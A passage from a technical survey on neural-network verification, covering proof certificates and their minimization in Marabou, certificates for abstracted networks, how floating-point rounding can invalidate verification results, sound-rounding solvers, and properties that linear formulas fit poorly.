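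These networks are small, and the tests ran without one of Marabou's important techniques, which derives tighter bounds from the ReLUs during the search. The Imandra program can check the lemmas this technique produces, but the soundness proof doesn't yet cover them.

### Shorter certificates

Lemmas also make up much of a certificate. Marabou records each lemma when it derives it, along with the lemma's multipliers, whether or not the final proof needs it. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for removing the unnecessary lemmas. The method starts from the contradiction in each leaf, finds the lemmas that supplied its bounds and all the lemmas those depend on, directly or indirectly, and deletes the rest.

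A further step uses the slack in each contradiction. Suppose the original bound on h2 in the two-neuron network had been 1.1 and a lemma had tightened it to 1. Without the lemma, the first leaf's largest value would be −0.1 instead of −0.2, which is still negative, so the leaf doesn't need the lemma.

On the aircraft networks, certificates contained about 302,000 vectors of multipliers on average. Tracing dependencies reduced this to 59,000, and using the slack reduced it to 53,000. The average checking time fell from 66 seconds to 8. Across six benchmarks, the version that Isac and colleagues recommend shortened certificates by 37% to 82% and increased verification time by at most about 20%.

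Saving memory also allowed more proofs to finish. With 16 GB, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of 180 aircraft queries. Dependency tracing alone eliminated these failures and raised the number of proved properties from 82 to 107. Using the slack as well produced shorter certificates but proved fewer properties, either 104 or 96 depending on the version.

One aircraft query either ran out of memory or produced a certificate that failed its check. Isac and colleagues suspect that numerical instability in Marabou was the cause. Without certificates, a faulty proof like this could be accepted as valid.

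The largest network in these tests has seven layers of 250 ReLUs. Isac and colleagues included every competition benchmark that the certificate-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle, so certificates are still impractical for most of the networks on which α,β-CROWN succeeds. Marabou's certificate format also doesn't cover the linear bounds that tools like α,β-CROWN rely on, but George and colleagues check certificates for bounds of this kind in Lean.

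### Certificates for abstract networks

If a verifier merges neurons first, a safety proof for the smaller network applies to the original only if there is also a proof that the smaller network over-approximates it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certificate that contains both proofs. The smaller network acts like an interpolant, since one proof connects it to the original network and the other shows that it is inconsistent with the unsafe outputs.

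Marabou would produce the part about safety. The other part uses the tool CORA, which replaces similar neurons with an interval, as Bassan and colleagues do. In one example, three neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and the outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5. Removing them adds an interval from −0.55 to −0.45 to the output. A checker only has to confirm, layer by layer, that the remaining weights are unchanged and that each interval follows from the ranges and weights of the removed neurons.

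The paper's translation of this example for Marabou shows why a mechanical check would help. It uses the interval from −0.05 to 0.45, the paper's range for the whole output, instead of the interval from −0.55 to −0.45. With those numbers, the smaller network no longer over-approximates the original.

Elboher and colleagues present the framework as work in progress. They give the proof rules, an algorithm and the worked example, but had not yet implemented or measured the framework. They expect shorter certificates because the networks are smaller, though the part about over-approximation adds some length.

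### Rounding

Even a perfect certificate applies to real numbers, but computers run networks with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. Suppose the two-neuron network rounded every result to two significant digits. For x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.052, the sum x1 + x2 rounds to 1.1, so h1 is 0.1. The difference x1 − x2 rounds to 0.95, so h2 is 0.95. The hidden values add up to 1.05, which violates the interpolant h1 + h2 ≤ 1, even though the interpolant is valid over the real numbers.

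The output is still safe here because the unsafe region starts at 1.2. The interpolant h1 + h2 ≤ 1.1, halfway across the gap, holds for these rounded values and excludes unsafe outputs. An interpolant with some room on both sides is therefore a better choice for a network that rounds, provided the rounding error has a proven limit. Real networks usually use 32-bit numbers, which would keep the errors in this example below one part in a million, but larger networks accumulate errors over many operations.

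Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can invalidate actual verification results. They dimmed an image until the complete verifier MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then used the verifier to find a permitted image that was very close to being misclassified, and made tiny random changes to it. They tried this on 32 digits and 32 CIFAR10 photographs, with five different routines for computing the network's convolutions. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that MIPVerify had ruled out. The least precise routine accounted for 32 of the 82.

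MIPVerify also uses floating-point numbers, so some of these failures may come from the verifier rather than the network. An exact solver would prevent only the verifier's errors.

A wide margin helps in practice. The largest difference between class scores that a successful attack overcame was 0.00032. The incomplete verifier CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the dimmed ones, because its looser bounds acted as a margin. But Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary margin gives no guarantee, because a network can amplify small errors. They built a network that makes CROWN give a wrong result.

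*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) extends this attack to networks with hidden switches. In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic it equals 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it subtracts first. A network that contains such a sum can therefore behave differently depending on the order of operations. The paper's networks behave one way in theory and another in a particular deployment, and they misled every verifier tested. The first attack is more relevant to networks that nobody has tampered with.

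### What sound rounding offers

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the resulting interval always contains the exact value. However, Szász and colleagues prove that the interval may not contain the value the deployed network computes, because that network may add the same numbers in a different order. On graphics processors, the order can change from one run to the next. The guarantee extends to the deployed network only if the verifier accounts for the orders that network might use.

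Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, built a solver called JET that rounds this way on both ordinary and graphics processors. They compared it with four verifiers on nine small test networks, with a limit of five minutes each, and switched off the quick searches for counterexamples that most verifiers run first. JET, Marabou and NeuralSAT found violations in two of the networks, but on a graphics processor, PyRAT declared both safe and α,β-CROWN declared one safe. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT had made no errors on this benchmark with their competition settings.

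JET gave no wrong answers, but it timed out on the other seven networks and didn't prove any network safe. The test therefore shows that rounding can be a problem in leading verifiers, but gives little evidence about whether JET can replace them. PyRAT's version with sound rounding runs only on ordinary processors, and it settled one of the nine networks.

The formula could instead include the rounding, since some SMT solvers support floating-point arithmetic. Interpolation is harder with rounding because Farkas' lemma depends on rearranging sums and cancelling variables. In the example with two digits, x2 should cancel between the neurons but doesn't, because the two results round differently. Solvers commonly translate floating-point operations into Boolean circuits, with 32 true/false variables for each 32-bit number. Interpolants still exist, but they may be complicated conditions on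 individual bits instead of a few linear inequalities. The formula would also describe only one order of operations.

Another option is to restrict the network's weights and activations to widely spaced values, so that the computer can round each result to the correct one and remove the error completely. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach, and binarized networks are its extreme case. The interpolants that Narodytska and colleagues used in 2017 therefore avoid most of this problem, but they require the network to be restricted in this way.

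### Properties and networks that linear formulas don't fit

Many useful properties are hard to express as linear inequalities. For example, when someone rotates an image of a digit, each pixel depends on the sine and cosine of the angle. A box around all the rotated versions is easy to write down, but it also contains many images that aren't rotations, and one of those may make the proof fail.

Text is even harder to cover. One of Isac and colleagues' benchmarks tests small changes to the list of numbers that represents a sentence. The box containing these changes includes points that no sentence produces, and it may leave out a paraphrase whose numbers are very different. A correct proof for the box may therefore not cover the rewordings that matter.

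Some properties compare two runs of a network, such as the property that raising x1 never lowers y in the two-neuron network. This property is linear if the formula contains two copies of the network, but the second copy doubles the number of ReLUs and squares the number of on/off combinations, from 4 to 16 here. Other properties concern frequencies, such as "at most 1% of inputs are unsafe". Checking these requires volumes or probabilities, not just whether a violation exists.

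For activation functions that aren't piecewise linear, such as the sigmoid, a proof also relies on the enclosure around each curve being correct. Desmartin and colleagues point out that Marabou doesn't yet produce certificates for such enclosures, so their checker can't check them. JET's intervals can in principle handle a sigmoid directly, but Tsao and Talbot tested only ReLU networks.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, go further beyond linear arithmetic because their attention layers multiply computed values by each other and then apply exponentials. George and colleagues define attention exactly in Lean, which makes it possible to state and prove its properties, but there seems to be no published experiment with interpolants for an attention layer.
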